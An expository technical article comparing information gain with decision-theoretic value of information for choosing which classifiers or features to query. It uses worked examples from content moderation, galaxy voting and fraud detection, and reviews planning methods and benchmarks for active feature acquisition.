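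Every sufficiently regular concave function of the label probabilities is the expected loss of some decision problem. If every mistake loses 1, the function is 1 minus the highest label probability. Entropy is the expected loss of a forecaster who must report a probability for each label and loses $-\log_2$ of the probability reported for the true one. If the prior probability of a violation is 0.2, an honest forecaster loses 2.32 when the message is a violation and 0.32 when it is acceptable, so the expected loss is 0.72, which is the entropy. Information gain is therefore also a value of information, but for the forecaster's decision rather than the platform's.

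DeGroot proves that expected gains add up over successive observations under every measure in the scheme, so this property, a common argument for entropy, is not unique to entropy. In the screening example, consulting A is worth 0.54, and consulting B afterwards, whatever A returns, is worth another 0.17 on average. The total is 0.71, which is the value of consulting both together.

Sometimes the choice of measure cannot affect the ranking. If adding random noise to one source's results can reproduce another's, every concave measure rates the first source at least as highly as the second. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains this result, due to the statistician David Blackwell. It applies to A and B as first calls, because randomly flagging 94% of the messages B flags and 16% of those B clears would reproduce A's error rates exactly. Before query costs, A therefore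 cannot be worth more than B under any prior or losses. Measures can disagree about which of two sources is better only when neither source's results can be reproduced by adding noise to the other's.

### Information that cannot change the decision

Suppose the system calls B first and B clears the message. The probability of a violation is then 0.013, with an entropy of 0.10 bits. Calling A would move the probability to 0.056 if A flags the message or 0.0016 if A clears it. The information gain is about 0.021 bits, a fifth of the remaining uncertainty. But both probabilities are below the cut-off of 1/6, so the system would pass the message either way, and the value of the call is zero.

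For two labels, *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) describes the graph of expected loss against the probability of one label as a tent, with straight sides and a peak at the cut-off. A source that only moves the probability along one side has no value, because the average of points on a straight line is on the same line. But the entropy graph is curved everywhere, so any source that can change the probability reduces expected entropy.

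For a similar reason, information gain can be high for distinctions that do not matter to the user. Suppose a message must be either spam or a scam, each equally likely, and the platform blocks both. A classifier that tells them apart perfectly provides a full bit of information but has no decision value. Merging the two labels fixes this case, but it does not help with the call to A after B's clearance, because there the labels already match the available actions.

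### Two sources ranked in opposite orders

The measures can also disagree when both sources are useful. Suppose the platform can check a message against one of two lists. A match list of known violating texts catches 40% of violations and no acceptable messages. A safe list of approved messages matches 40% of acceptable messages and no violations.

In every 1,000 messages, the match list identifies 80 of the 200 violations. Of the other 920 messages, 120 (13%) are violations. This rate is below the cut-off, so the system passes all 920 and loses 600 units. The expected loss falls from 0.80 to 0.60 per message, so the match list is worth 0.20 per message.

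The safe list matches 320 of the 800 acceptable messages. Violations make up 29% of the remaining 680 messages, so the system blocks all 680 and loses one unit on each of the 480 acceptable ones. The expected loss per message falls from 0.80 to 0.48, so the safe list is worth 0.32 per message.

| Source | Information gain | Value when a miss loses 5 and a wrongful block 1 | Value when either mistake loses 1 |
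|---|---|---|---|
| Match list | 0.208 bits | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Safe list | 0.128 bits | 0.32 | 0 |

The match list has the higher information gain because a match raises the probability of a violation from 0.2 to 1, which is a large change. But the platform would have blocked the 80 matching messages anyway. The safe list helps the platform more because it prevents 320 wrongful blocks without letting any violation through.

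### Why equal error costs make agreement likelier

If a miss and a wrongful block lose the same amount, the cut-off is one half and the order of the two lists reverses, so information gain now ranks them correctly. The system would pass every message by default. The match list prevents 80 misses per thousand. The safe list changes nothing, because even the messages it does not recognise are more likely to be acceptable than not.

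With two labels and equal losses, entropy and expected loss both peak at a probability of 1/2 and fall as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so a posterior with lower entropy always has a lower chance of error. With the platform's losses, the expected loss peaks at 1/6. As the probability rises from 1/6 to 1/2, the expected loss falls even though entropy increases.

Even with equal losses, entropy and error rate can rank sources differently, because a source produces several posteriors and the two measures average them differently. Suppose two labels are equally likely. One source reveals the label on half of all items and returns nothing on the rest, while another is right 80% of the time. The first source provides more information (0.5 bits versus 0.28) because entropy falls steeply as a posterior nears certainty, but it leaves a higher chance of error (25% versus 20%).

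With three or more labels, entropy and the chance of error can rank even single posteriors differently. Norcliffe and colleagues construct a case with three equally likely classes and two features. The first feature nearly rules out one class and leaves the other two at 48% each. The second raises one class to 70% and leaves the others at 15% each. Information gain is slightly higher for the first feature, at 0.407 bits versus 0.402, but the chance of error is 52% after the first and only 30% after the second.

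Gao and Koller report similar results from their two rewards but don't give separate figures for each. The rewards were likely to agree in their experiments because the losses were equal and so were the starting probabilities. Also, after a few classifiers, most of the probability was usually on a few classes, which makes the problem more like the two-label case. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how the rewards would compare on a platform where one mistake is five times as bad as the other.

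### The case for each measure

The value of information measures how much a query is expected to reduce the user's loss from mistakes. It is in the same unit as the query cost, so comparing the two shows whether the query is worth making. A query has zero value if no possible result would change the decision.

Critics of choosing observations by their expected reduction in loss can object that the losses are often guesses. A platform may be unable to say whether missing a violation is three times or ten times as bad as a wrongful block. Information gain can be calculated without these losses, and the same posterior may serve several later decisions with different losses. One team might use it to block a message, another to suspend the sender's account, and a third to compile statistics.

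But choosing entropy is also a choice of losses. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show this for two labels. Let $r$ be the cut-off of a two-action decision, and scale the losses so that a miss loses $1-r$ and a wrongful block loses $r$. The expected loss is then $R_r(p)=\min\{(1-r)p,\;r(1-p)\}$, and

$$H(p)=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\int_0^1\frac{R_r(p)}{r(1-r)}\,dr.$$

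Information gain is therefore a weighted total of decision values over every possible cut-off. The weight $1/(r(1-r))$ is about 25 times as large at a cut-off of 1% as at 50%, so information gain gives much more weight to decisions that require near certainty. Frankel and Kamenica also point out that entropy is not the expected loss of any decision problem whose losses are all finite. The forecaster's loss has no upper limit, whereas the platform never loses more than 5 on a message.

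This formula also shows that calling A after B has cleared a message helps only someone whose cut-off lies between 0.0016 and 0.056. If a missed violation meant a loss of 50 units instead of 5, the cut-off would be about 0.02 and the call would be worth 0.39. Anyone who expects to make decisions with cut-offs in that range later has a reason to value those 0.021 bits. A platform that knows what its later decisions will be can do better by adding up their expected losses. This sum is also concave, so it fits DeGroot's scheme, and it leaves out decisions that nobody will make. If only the size of the loss is uncertain, the platform can average the decision values over the plausible range of losses.

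A second argument for information gain is that it can still rank sources when they all have zero decision value. This happens when no single result can move the posterior across the cut-off, although two together might change the decision. However, information gain also scores one source at a time, so it can miss pairs that are valuable only together.

Whether a small amount of information has any value depends on how it is spread over the items. Suppose the safe list recognises only 1% of acceptable messages. It provides about 0.0026 bits and is worth 0.008 per message, because it prevents eight wrongful blocks per thousand messages. A classifier that is right 53.7% of the time on each kind of message provides the same number of bits, but it is worth nothing because its results move the probability too little to change the system's decision to block. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in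 the Value of Information* (2024) proves general versions of both cases. The first small amount of information has positive value in any non-trivial problem if the information suits the decision as well as possible, but almost always has no value if it suits the decision as badly as possible.

Information gain is also less sensitive to errors in the posterior. When the system overstated the probability of a violation after A's flag as 0.9, B's computed decision value fell to zero. B's information gain would have fallen only from 0.71 to 0.30 bits, which would still have favoured consulting B. But information gain also stays positive when the system should stop.

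### A related result about training labels

*Classification-risk-optimal label acquisition* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) proves that posterior uncertainty does not, in general, rank observations by their value for classification. The result concerns labels acquired to train a classifier, not sources consulted about a single item.

In one example, the features $y_1$ and $y_2$ are normally distributed, and the true boundary between the classes is the line $y_1=0$. The entropy of an item's label depends only on $y_1$. The label's value for training depends on $y_1$ too, but it also grows in proportion to $1+y_2^2$, because items far out along the boundary are better for estimating its tilt. Suppose the log-odds of the first class equal $y_1$. An item at (0, 0) then has the maximum entropy of 1 bit and an item at (1, 2) has only 0.84 bits, but the second item's label is nearly four times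 as valuable for training.

The practical advantage is less clear. On satellite-image data, their method did not consistently beat methods that simply request the labels with the highest posterior uncertainty, and the differences became small as the labelling budget grew.

The platform faces a similar choice when it can pay a moderator to check only some messages, though for a different reason. A perfect answer is worth 0.5 units for a message with a 0.5 probability of violation and 0.8 units for one with a 0.2 probability, even though the second message's label is less uncertain.

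### Subtracting the price or dividing by it

A system can subtract a source's cost from its gain, which gives the net value, or divide the gain by the cost, which gives the gain per unit of cost. When the gain is the fall in expected loss, both methods give the same answer on whether a single call is worth making, because the net value is positive exactly when the ratio is above 1. However, they can rank the sources differently.

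Suppose B's price drops from 0.25 to 0.20. B then has the higher net value, at 0.71 − 0.20 = 0.51 compared with 0.49 for A. But A, at 0.05 per call, still has the higher value per unit spent, at 10.8 compared with 3.55 for B.

If the system can make only one call and the platform keeps whatever it does not spend, subtracting a call's cost from its value is correct by definition. B is then better, with a total expected cost of 0.29 per message compared with 0.31 for A. A is better under a fixed budget of 50 units for 1,000 messages, because the platform could call A on all of them and save 540 units, or call B on 250 of them and save about 178. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan derive the corresponding rule for training labels under a fixed average budget, which is to buy a label if its value per unit of cost exceeds a threshold.

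A is also the better first call if the system can consult several sources about one message, even without a fixed budget. Calling A first, and B only if A flags the message, brings the total to 0.271 per message. Division selects the better first call here but, like subtraction, does not account for later calls. It can also favour very cheap sources that achieve little. At a price of 0.0005, the safe list that recognises 1% of acceptable messages would return 16 units per unit spent and rank above A.

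Subtracting a source's cost from its gain in bits also requires an exchange rate between bits and money, such as Gao and Koller's $1/\tau$. No single rate is right for the screening example, because the loss saved per bit depends on the source and on earlier results. When each source is called first, A saves 2.1 units of loss per bit, B 1.4, the match list 1.0 and the safe list (the version that recognises 40% of acceptable messages) 2.5. After B has cleared a message, calling A still provides bits but saves no loss. Dividing bits by cost can rank sources without an exchange rate, but it does not show when to stop consulting them.

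*Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses information gain only to choose the next question. Its system asks users follow-up questions to find the right help page or identify a bird. A separate controller, trained with a penalty for wrong answers and a smaller one for each question, decides whether to ask again or answer. In simulated tests of both tasks, the system was more than twice as accurate with at most five turns of interaction as classification without questions. Because every question carries the same penalty, the system can rank questions by information gain alone, while the penalties determine when it stops.

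## When looking one step ahead fails

Myopic selection values each source as if the system had to answer immediately after consulting it. But once the system has the result, it checks whether another source is worth consulting. Heckerman and colleagues point out that this contradicts the procedure's own assumption.

A planner also counts what later queries could contribute. Let $e$ be the results so far, $p_e$ the posterior, and $V_k(e)$ the lowest expected total of losses and query costs when the system can make at most $k$ more queries. Then $V_0(e)=R(p_e)$ and

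$$V_k(e)=\min\Big\{R(p_e),\ \min_s\Big[c_s+\sum_x P(x_s=x\mid e)\,V_{k-1}(e,x)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the expected loss of answering now. The bracket contains the price of source $s$ plus the cost of continuing, averaged over the source's possible results. Aronsson and colleagues use an equivalent recursion to compare methods by the number of steps, $k$, that they look ahead. Myopic choice uses $k=1$, and the best policy sets $k$ to the number of sources. The number of cases to consider grows quickly with $k$. With ten sources that each return one of two results, it rises from 20 at $k=1$ to 967,680 at $k=5$.

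### Evidence too weak to change the decision alone

Suppose B has cleared a message, which leaves a 0.013 probability of a violation. The platform can still call A and another classifier with the same error rates as A, whose errors are independent of A's given the label. If it calls only one of them, a flag raises the probability to 0.056, as before. That is below the 1/6 cut-off for blocking, so each call is worth nothing by itself. Flags from both raise the probability to 0.210, which is enough to block the message. Both would flag 5% of the messages that B clears, and blocking those messages saves an average of 0.013 per cleared message.

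A myopic system never makes the first of these calls. A planner would make the second call only if the first flagged the message, so it would average 1.21 calls per message, and this plan is better than stopping only if each call costs less than about 0.011. A call to A actually costs 0.05, so the myopic system is right to stop.

Stopping too early does more damage when there are many weak sources and consulting each one adds little to the loss. Suppose a galaxy is a spiral with probability 0.75 and elliptical otherwise, and any mistake has a loss of 1. Volunteers classify it correctly 60% of the time, independently given the label. The system's answer changes only if "elliptical" leads by at least three votes, so one or two votes have no value. But 25 votes reduce the expected loss from mistakes from 0.25 to 0.125. If each vote adds 0.002 to the loss, all 25 add 0.05, which is well below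 that reduction, yet a myopic system would request none of them.

Heckerman and colleagues designed a procedure to find such cases:

1. Compute the net value of each source alone. If any is positive, consult the source with the highest.
2. Otherwise, sort the sources by net value and compute the net value of consulting the first two together, then the first three, and so on.
3. If any of these sets has a positive net value, consult the first source on the list and repeat the procedure with the new posterior.

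Valuing a set of sources exactly means considering every combination of results, and 25 sources with two possible results each have about 34 million combinations. Heckerman and colleagues avoid this by using the logarithm of each likelihood ratio, called the weight of evidence. The weights of independent results add up, and the decision changes when their sum crosses a threshold. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many weights is approximately normal. Its mean and variance under each label are the sums of the individual means and variances, so the probability of crossing the threshold is approximately an area under a normal curve.

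In the galaxy example, the threshold is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. For 25 votes, the sum has a mean of 2.03 if the galaxy is elliptical and −2.03 if it is a spiral, with a standard deviation of 1.99 either way. The sum therefore crosses the threshold with probability 0.68 for an elliptical galaxy and 0.06 for a spiral. This gives an estimated value of 0.127 for the 25 votes, close to the exact 0.125.

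The approximation requires two labels, two possible decisions and, except in some special cases, independence given the label. The sorting step is also crude. When no source can change the decision alone, they all have zero value and the procedure sorts them by price, so a cheap but useless source can come first. Heckerman and colleagues did not test their procedure against myopic choice, but they mention a 1968 study of congenital heart disease in which myopic choice barely reduced a program's diagnostic accuracy.

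Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, estimate the value of long runs of votes by simulation. Their method needs one model that predicts the correct answer from the votes so far and another that predicts the next vote. It works as follows:

1. Draw a next vote from the vote model, add it to the history, and continue until no more votes are available.
2. Draw a correct answer from the posterior at the end of the run.
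3. Go back along the run and check whether the answer the system would have given at each point matches the one drawn.
4. After many runs, combine those that share the same early votes. Work backwards from the last vote to compare the average reward for stopping with the average reward for continuing.

Each run tests stopping at every length, so the method can examine long sequences with relatively few runs. Sampling the correct answer at the end of a run also reduces the harm from overconfident early posteriors, because the answer model is most accurate when it has all the votes.

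Kamar and Horvitz tested the method on Galaxy Zoo, a project in which more than 100,000 volunteers cast 34 million votes to sort galaxies into six classes. The project accepted an answer if at least 80% of a galaxy's voters agreed on it and otherwise called the galaxy undecidable. The answer model used image measurements as well as votes. It was 88% accurate before any votes and about 98% accurate with many votes. The test covered 1,000 galaxies with an average of 44 votes each. A correct answer earned one dollar, and a vote cost between 0.01 cents and 1 cent.

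Looking one vote ahead gave the same results as collecting no votes, because no single vote could change the initial answer. Programs that looked 11 or 16 votes ahead still stopped too early on many galaxies. When each vote cost 0.01 cents, the simulation method was as accurate as collecting every vote but used 54% of them.

At that price, though, all 44 votes cost less than half a cent, while the improvement in accuracy is worth almost ten cents. Collecting every vote would achieve nearly all of the benefit, and the simulation saves only another fifth of a cent per galaxy. Careful planning matters more when votes are expensive enough that buying them all is wasteful. The correct answers were also defined by the volunteers' consensus, so enough votes were almost certain to reveal them. Collecting many votes helps less when the truth is independent of the consensus and volunteers make the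 same mistakes.

### Sources that inform only together

Suppose an account is fraudulent exactly when its stated country differs from the country it connects from. There are only two countries, equally common among both honest and fraudulent accounts, and one account in five is fraudulent. Learning either the stated country or the connection country alone doesn't change the probability of fraud, so each has zero information gain and zero value. Learning both reveals whether the account is fraudulent, so with the losses from the screening example, the pair is worth 0.80 per account, as much as perfect information. This pattern is called exclusive-or, because the label depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds.

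Ranking the sources by information gain therefore does not help either. Once the system has acquired one country, the other is worth 0.80, so a myopic system would acquire the second country if it already had the first, but it would not acquire the first.

In an exclusive-or, the sources are dependent given the label. If sources are independent given the label, two of them together provide at most the sum of the information each provides about the label alone. A system that assumes this independence will therefore treat the two countries as worthless however far ahead it plans. Planning further ahead can help only if the system models how the sources depend on each other.

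With such a model, the system can compute the value of pairs as well as single sources. Gao and Koller's 351 letter classifiers form 61,425 pairs. Evaluating them all at every decision is a lot of work, but it can be done in advance. Pairs are not always enough. If three independent features are each present half the time, and the label depends on whether an odd number of them are present, then no single feature or pair provides any information about the label.

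### A source that says only which other source to consult

A multilingual platform receives messages equally often in five languages, and in each language one message in five is a violation. A language identifier costs 0.01 per call and is always right. Each language has a specialist classifier that costs 0.10 per call. It is right 95% of the time on messages in its own language and guesses at random on the rest.

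Knowing a message's language doesn't help predict whether it is a violation, so the language identifier is worth nothing by itself. A specialist chosen without knowing the language is worth 0.062, less than its fee. A myopic system therefore stops immediately and blocks every message, with an expected loss of 0.80. A planner calls the identifier first and then the matching specialist. Its total loss is 0.20 per message, with 0.11 from fees and 0.09 from errors.

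Norcliffe and colleagues analyse a version with no prices. There are $d$ random binary features, and one more feature indicates which of them is the label. The best policy acquires the indicator and then the feature it indicates, which takes two acquisitions. A policy that maximises information gain starts with one of the binary features, because each has a $1/d$ chance of being the label while the indicator alone provides no information. It acquires the indicator second, since the indicator might now show that the feature already acquired is the label. If the label is a different feature, the policy needs a third acquisition, so it averages $3-1/d$ acquisitions.

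Here a myopic policy wastes at most one acquisition, because the indicator becomes informative after the first mistake. The loss is larger when the first wrong choice uses a lot of resources, when the system stops before choosing any source, or when many wrong sources still seem worth consulting.

Norcliffe and colleagues also prove that no score based only on the joint distribution of one feature and the label can select the indicator first. A successful score has to account for the possible values of features that the system has not yet acquired. Averaging a feature's information gain over all the values the other features might take solves the indicator problem but takes too much computation for most real problems.

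### Policies that learn to plan

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. Developers take past items with known features and labels, hide the features, and let the program reveal them one at a time. Each revealed feature adds a penalty, as does any mistake in the final answer. The program can learn to start with the language identifier, because attempts that begin that way end with lower total penalties. But the benefit appears only at the end, mixed with the effects of all the later choices, so training is difficult. Some developers add a reward after each step for reducing uncertainty. This makes learning easier, but Aronsson and colleagues warn that it can make the policy more myopic.

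Valancius, Lennon and Oliva (2023), in *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition*, search for useful sets of features without reinforcement learning. For each new item, their program finds the training items, usually five, that are most similar to it on the features acquired so far. It then tries a few thousand random subsets of the remaining features. For each subset, it computes the average loss the classifier would have on the similar items if it were also given those features, and adds the subset's cost. If acquiring nothing gives the lowest total, the program stops. Otherwise it acquires the feature in the best subset that would reduce the loss most by itself, then searches again.

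This search can find the two countries in the fraud example because it evaluates them as a pair. It handles the language identifier less well. With exact probabilities, the best fixed set on the multilingual platform is the identifier plus all five specialists, at a total cost of 0.60. This is lower than the 0.80 for blocking every message, so the program would continue. But it would call a specialist first, because the identifier alone does not reduce the loss. The search assumes that the system will acquire the same set whatever the results, so it does not account for the identifier's main benefit, which is that the system can skip four specialists.

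Aronsson and colleagues suggest another way to choose within a set, which is to take the member that contributes most once all the others are known. Applied to losses in this example, their rule selects the identifier, because removing it from the set adds 0.51 to the expected loss, while removing one specialist adds 0.14.

Valancius and colleagues report better results than several reinforcement-learning and myopic methods. On full 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, their program was more accurate than a reinforcement-learning system while acquiring many fewer pixels. They also trained a model to imitate the program's choices. This model performed about as well without having to search through subsets for each new item.

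Norcliffe and colleagues average over possible values of the missing features inside a neural network. The network converts each feature into a random numerical code and predicts the label from the codes. For features not yet acquired, the program draws many possible codes. It measures how strongly each feature's code affects the predicted probabilities, gives more weight to the more likely labels, and acquires the feature with the largest average effect. In their tests, this method reliably outperformed a range of others. Aronsson and colleagues object that scores of this kind ignore acquisition costs.

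*BRiG-AFA* (Feng, Li and Li, 2026) learns a version of the recursion at the start of this section. It first trains a classifier that can work with any subset of features, then a network that predicts the classifier's loss after one more acquisition. A second network predicts the final loss when two acquisitions remain, using the first network's lowest prediction as its target, and so on for larger budgets. At each step, the policy acquires the feature with the lowest predicted final loss for the remaining budget.

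Feng and colleagues compared this policy with one that used the one-step network every time, which isolates the effect of looking further ahead. On a synthetic task with a feature that indicates which others matter, planning raised accuracy by 4.84 percentage points with two acquisitions, 4.39 with three, and 0.75 with eight. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, the policy could choose from 20 pixels. With four acquisitions, it was 49.8% accurate, compared with 39.6% for the one-step version.

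That 10-point gain is partly due to a weak baseline. Averaged over five budgets, the one-step version was 52.6% accurate on the clothing images, barely better than picking pixels at random (52.4%). Feng and colleagues did not compare their policy with other recent planning methods. On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset, planning reduced accuracy by almost 1 point with two or four acquisitions and raised it by about as much with eight or sixteen. Each network learns from the predictions of the one before it, so errors can build up as the policy looks further ahead.

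### A common benchmark

Most of these comparisons used different datasets, classifiers and budgets. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods under common conditions on 13 datasets, including medical records, images and synthetic data. Three methods were myopic, four used reinforcement learning, one was the subset search of Valancius and colleagues, and two chose the same features for every item. For the main results, all the methods used the same classifier, so differences in accuracy came from the choice of features. One set of tests gave every item the same fixed budget, and another let each method decide when to stop.

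The myopic methods all choose the feature with the highest information gain per unit of cost but estimate the gain differently. One generates plausible values for the missing features. Another trains a network to pick the feature that gives the best prediction one step later. The third, the value network described earlier, predicts each feature's information gain directly. These networks reduce modelling and computation, but the choice is just as myopic, since even a perfect estimate of the language identifier's information gain would be zero.

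Schütz and colleagues designed one synthetic dataset to expose this weakness. Each item belongs to one of eight classes and one of $n$ contexts. Each item has $n$ blocks of ten features, and only the block for its context contains information about the class. One extra feature reveals the context. In the noise-free version, every feature in the other blocks equals 0.5.

The best policy acquires the context feature and then averages 2.25 acquisitions in the correct block, for a total of 3.25. The myopic policy skips the context feature because it provides no information about the class. Instead, it checks the same position in one block after another until it finds a value other than 0.5 or runs out of blocks. In the first round, the correct block has such a value with probability 3/8, so the expected number of checks is

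$$\frac38\cdot\frac{n+1}{2}+\frac58\,n=\frac{13n+3}{16}.$$

With five contexts, this first round takes 4.25 acquisitions on average and provides less information than the context feature and one more feature would. Schütz and colleagues prove that the myopic policy needs $13(2n+1)/16$ acquisitions on average to identify the class.

| Contexts | Myopic policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
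| 2 | 4.06 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 3.25 |

Few of the learned policies found the best plan. With fixed budgets and five contexts, only one reinforcement-learning method regularly acquired the context feature, though not always first, and another never acquired it. The subset search did not use the context feature but still did better than the myopic methods, so it benefited from planning in a different way.

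On the other datasets, the myopic methods were often among the most accurate. When methods could choose when to stop, planning had a clear advantage on Fashion-MNIST, data from a clinical trial of HIV treatments, and the synthetic contexts. The subset search performed well on all three. Reinforcement learning generally did worse, and its results often varied widely between runs. On some datasets, including one on diabetes, a single fixed set of features was as good as any adaptive method.

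Reinforcement learning might do better than it did in this comparison. Schütz and colleagues gave all four methods the same amount of training and mostly kept the original settings, and they acknowledge that some might have improved with more training. A developer could also justify more tuning for a deployed system than for a benchmark with 13 datasets. But the instability is itself a practical problem, since a developer may have to train several policies to get one that works.

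The subset search can overpay for features because it considers prices when it compares subsets but not when it picks a feature from the winning subset. In a dataset where every useful feature had an equally informative copy at twice the price, it sometimes bought the expensive copy.

The benchmark provides little evidence about the galaxy-vote problem, in which no single result can change the decision. Its myopic methods rank features by information gain, which is usually positive even for weak evidence, and because their budgets are fixed, nothing makes them stop early. A myopic system that compares the value of information with its price, as in the screening example, could do much worse.

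### Testing synergy directly

In *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?*, Li, Bouma and Dhali (2026) examined exclusive-or more closely. Synergy is the information that two features provide only in combination. Their policy scores both single features and pairs. If a pair has the best score after costs, the policy acquires the feature in it that is more informative alone, then scores everything again.

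In their controlled test, two features cost 1 and 5 units, and 22 others provided varying amounts of independent information. As the researchers gradually changed the pair's effect from a simple sum to pure exclusive-or, the policy's average accuracy advantage over three other methods rose from 0.007 to 0.077 with a budget of 8, enough to buy both features. Under pure exclusive-or, the policy beat the subset search by 0.092 but roughly tied with a method that acquires features in a fixed order of importance. If every item needs the same pair, a fixed order can include both features without planning for each item.

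To confirm that scoring pairs caused the gain, Li and colleagues removed the pair scores. The policy then did worse than the other methods, by 0.043 under pure exclusive-or.

Budgets of 3 and 5 could not cover both features, yet the pair's score still influenced the policy's choices. At a budget of 5, the policy usually spent everything on the more expensive feature, which is useless alone. Its accuracy was 0.051 to 0.057 below the average of the other methods. Excluding pairs that the remaining budget could not cover put its accuracy about 0.064 above the others at both budgets. Looking at pairs therefore lowers accuracy if the system does not check that it has enough budget left for both features.

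The results on real data were mixed. On intensive-care records, the policy beat the average of eight other methods by 0.026 with five features but fell 0.011 behind with fifteen. The strongest synergy in these records, between a measure of consciousness and the blood oxygen level, was only 0.0127 bits. Removing the pair scores did not change the policy's early advantage, so that advantage had another cause. On MiniBooNE, the policy was significantly less accurate in 22 of 24 comparisons. It acquired the same features for every item, so it gained nothing from adapting.

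Li and colleagues also tested whether the remaining problem was that the policy could not undo early choices. They let a program swap features in and out afterwards to raise the set's total score. Accuracy did not significantly improve in any of nine tests and fell significantly in seven. More thorough planning could not fix the underlying problem, which was that the total added up the features' scores without fully discounting overlap. Ten identical copies of a feature would score ten times as much as one, although the last nine add no information.

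### Where planning pays

Planning is most useful when one query makes later queries more valuable. The language identifier does this by showing which specialist to call, and the stated country does it by making the connection country informative. In a long run of votes, each vote brings the posterior closer to a point where another could change the decision. When sources overlap, each makes the others less valuable, and the source that is best alone is usually a good first choice. The strong myopic results on many of the benchmark datasets are consistent with this.

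The benefit of planning also depends on the acquisition budget. On Feng and colleagues' synthetic task, planning had no advantage with one acquisition, because there was no later step to plan for. The advantage was largest with two or three acquisitions and had almost disappeared by eight, when the one-step policy had acquired most of the useful features anyway. Planning therefore helps most when the budget is large enough to complete a good plan but too small to allow many wasted queries.

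Before building a planner, a designer can check a pool of trained classifiers for these conditions. The first step is to run all the classifiers on a sample of labelled items and compare each pair's value with the sum of its members' separate values. A pair worth much more than that sum is a sign that myopic choice will miss something. The designer should also check whether a low-cost source, such as a language identifier or a topic label, predicts which classifiers will be accurate on an item. In small pools, the designer can then compute the recursion exactly, as Khalaf and colleagues do for language models. In larger ones, the designer can keep myopic choice for most steps and add the few useful pairs or context sources as single options, each with a combined cost. For the multilingual platform, the single option "identify the language, then call the matching specialist" would be enough.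 It is worth 0.71 and costs 0.11, so even a myopic system would choose it.

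## How hard the best plan is, and when greedy choice comes close

A planner can find the best policy by working backwards, starting from the states in which the system has consulted every source. Let $V(e)$ be the lowest expected total of losses and query costs once the system has seen results $e$. Without a limit on the number of queries, the earlier recursion becomes

$$V(e)=\min\Big\{R(p_e),\ \min_{s}\Big[c_s+\sum_x P(x_s=x\mid e)\,V(e,x)\Big]\Big\},$$

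where $s$ ranges over the sources not yet consulted. This is a Bellman equation, the standard form for decisions made in sequence. If the first term is smaller, the system should answer. Otherwise it should consult the source with the smallest value in the bracket.

### The screening example solved exactly

With classifiers A and B, the screening example has nine states. The last column of the table gives the price of the best remaining query plus the expected total of any losses and query prices afterwards. $V$ is the smaller of the last two numbers in each row.

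| Results so far | Messages per 1,000 | Expected loss of answering now | Best query and its expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags, B flags | 179 | 0.045 | none left |
| A flags, B clears | 161 | 0.280 | none left |
| A clears, B flags | 51 | 0.627 | none left |
| A clears, B clears | 609 | 0.008 | none left |
| A flags | 340 | 0.471 | B, 0.406 |
| A clears | 660 | 0.152 | B, 0.306 |
| B flags | 230 | 0.174 | A, 0.224 |
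| B clears | 770 | 0.065 | A, 0.115 |
| None | 1,000 | 0.800 | A, 0.288 |

After A flags a message, B flags it too in 179 of 340 cases. Calling B therefore has an expected total of 0.25 + 0.53 × 0.045 + 0.47 × 0.280 = 0.406, which is less than the 0.471 for answering immediately. At the start, calling A has an expected total of 0.05 + 0.34 × 0.406 + 0.66 × 0.152 = 0.288, which confirms the plan found earlier. Myopic choice leads to the same plan here.

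The expected total of any fixed policy is a weighted average of its total on violations and its total on acceptable messages. Plotted against the share of violations, it is a straight line, and the best plan is the one whose line is lowest at that share. For A and B, five plans are best somewhere:

| Share of violations | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 2.7% | Pass everything |
| 2.7% to 23.7% | Call A, then B after a flag |
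| 23.7% to 34.8% | Call A only |
| 34.8% to 83.6% | Call A, then B after a clearance |
| Above 83.6% | Block everything |

Aronsson and colleagues describe planners that use these straight segments to avoid computing $V$ separately for every possible probability.

### How the number of states grows

A pool of $n$ yes-or-no sources, each used at most once, has $3^n$ states, which is 59,049 for ten sources and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Comparing whole policies one by one would take far longer than working through the states, since even five sources, with only 243 states, have about 284 billion policies.

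The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, a general model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the full state of its surroundings. In Aronsson and colleagues' version, the hidden part is the label together with the results that the unused sources would return. Because a query reveals some of this without changing it, the results so far determine all of the agent's probabilities and can serve as the state. General-purpose planning programs apply in principle, but they must handle the same number of states.

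If the sources are independent given the label, the system needs to store only which sources it has used and the current posterior. If the sources are also interchangeable, the number of votes for each answer is enough. For 25 equally accurate volunteers voting on a galaxy, this reduces the number of states from 847 billion to 351. This shortcut does not work for classifiers with different error rates and prices.

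### Where exact planning is feasible

Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, found a class of problems that a computer can solve exactly even with many variables. The variables must form a chain, meaning that once a variable's two neighbours are known, the others provide no further information about it. Their example is a building's temperature at each hour of the day, which a battery-powered sensor can measure only a few times.

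Once the noon temperature is known, the morning's readings add no information about the evening. The program can therefore find the best plan for each stretch between two measured hours and join these plans together. It handles both subset selection, where the planner fixes the hours in advance, and conditional plans, where each choice can depend on the earlier readings. In both versions, the amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables.

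If twelve temperature readings are taken at different hours of a 24-hour day, and each falls in one of ten bands, the hours and readings can combine in about $2.7\times10^{18}$ ways. But according to the leading term of Krause and Guestrin's formula, finding the best conditional plan takes about 330 million evaluations, which a computer can easily do.

Chains suit tasks such as labelling each word in a sentence, where an expert's answer about one word helps with the next. A pool of classifiers consulted about one message has a different structure. In the simplest case, naive Bayes, every classifier's output depends directly on the label. Krause and Guestrin show that both versions of the problem are much harder for this structure than for chains, and harder still for polytrees, which are networks of dependencies without loops.

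| Structure | Fixing a subset in advance | Finding a conditional plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes | PP-hard | PP-hard |
| Polytree | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |

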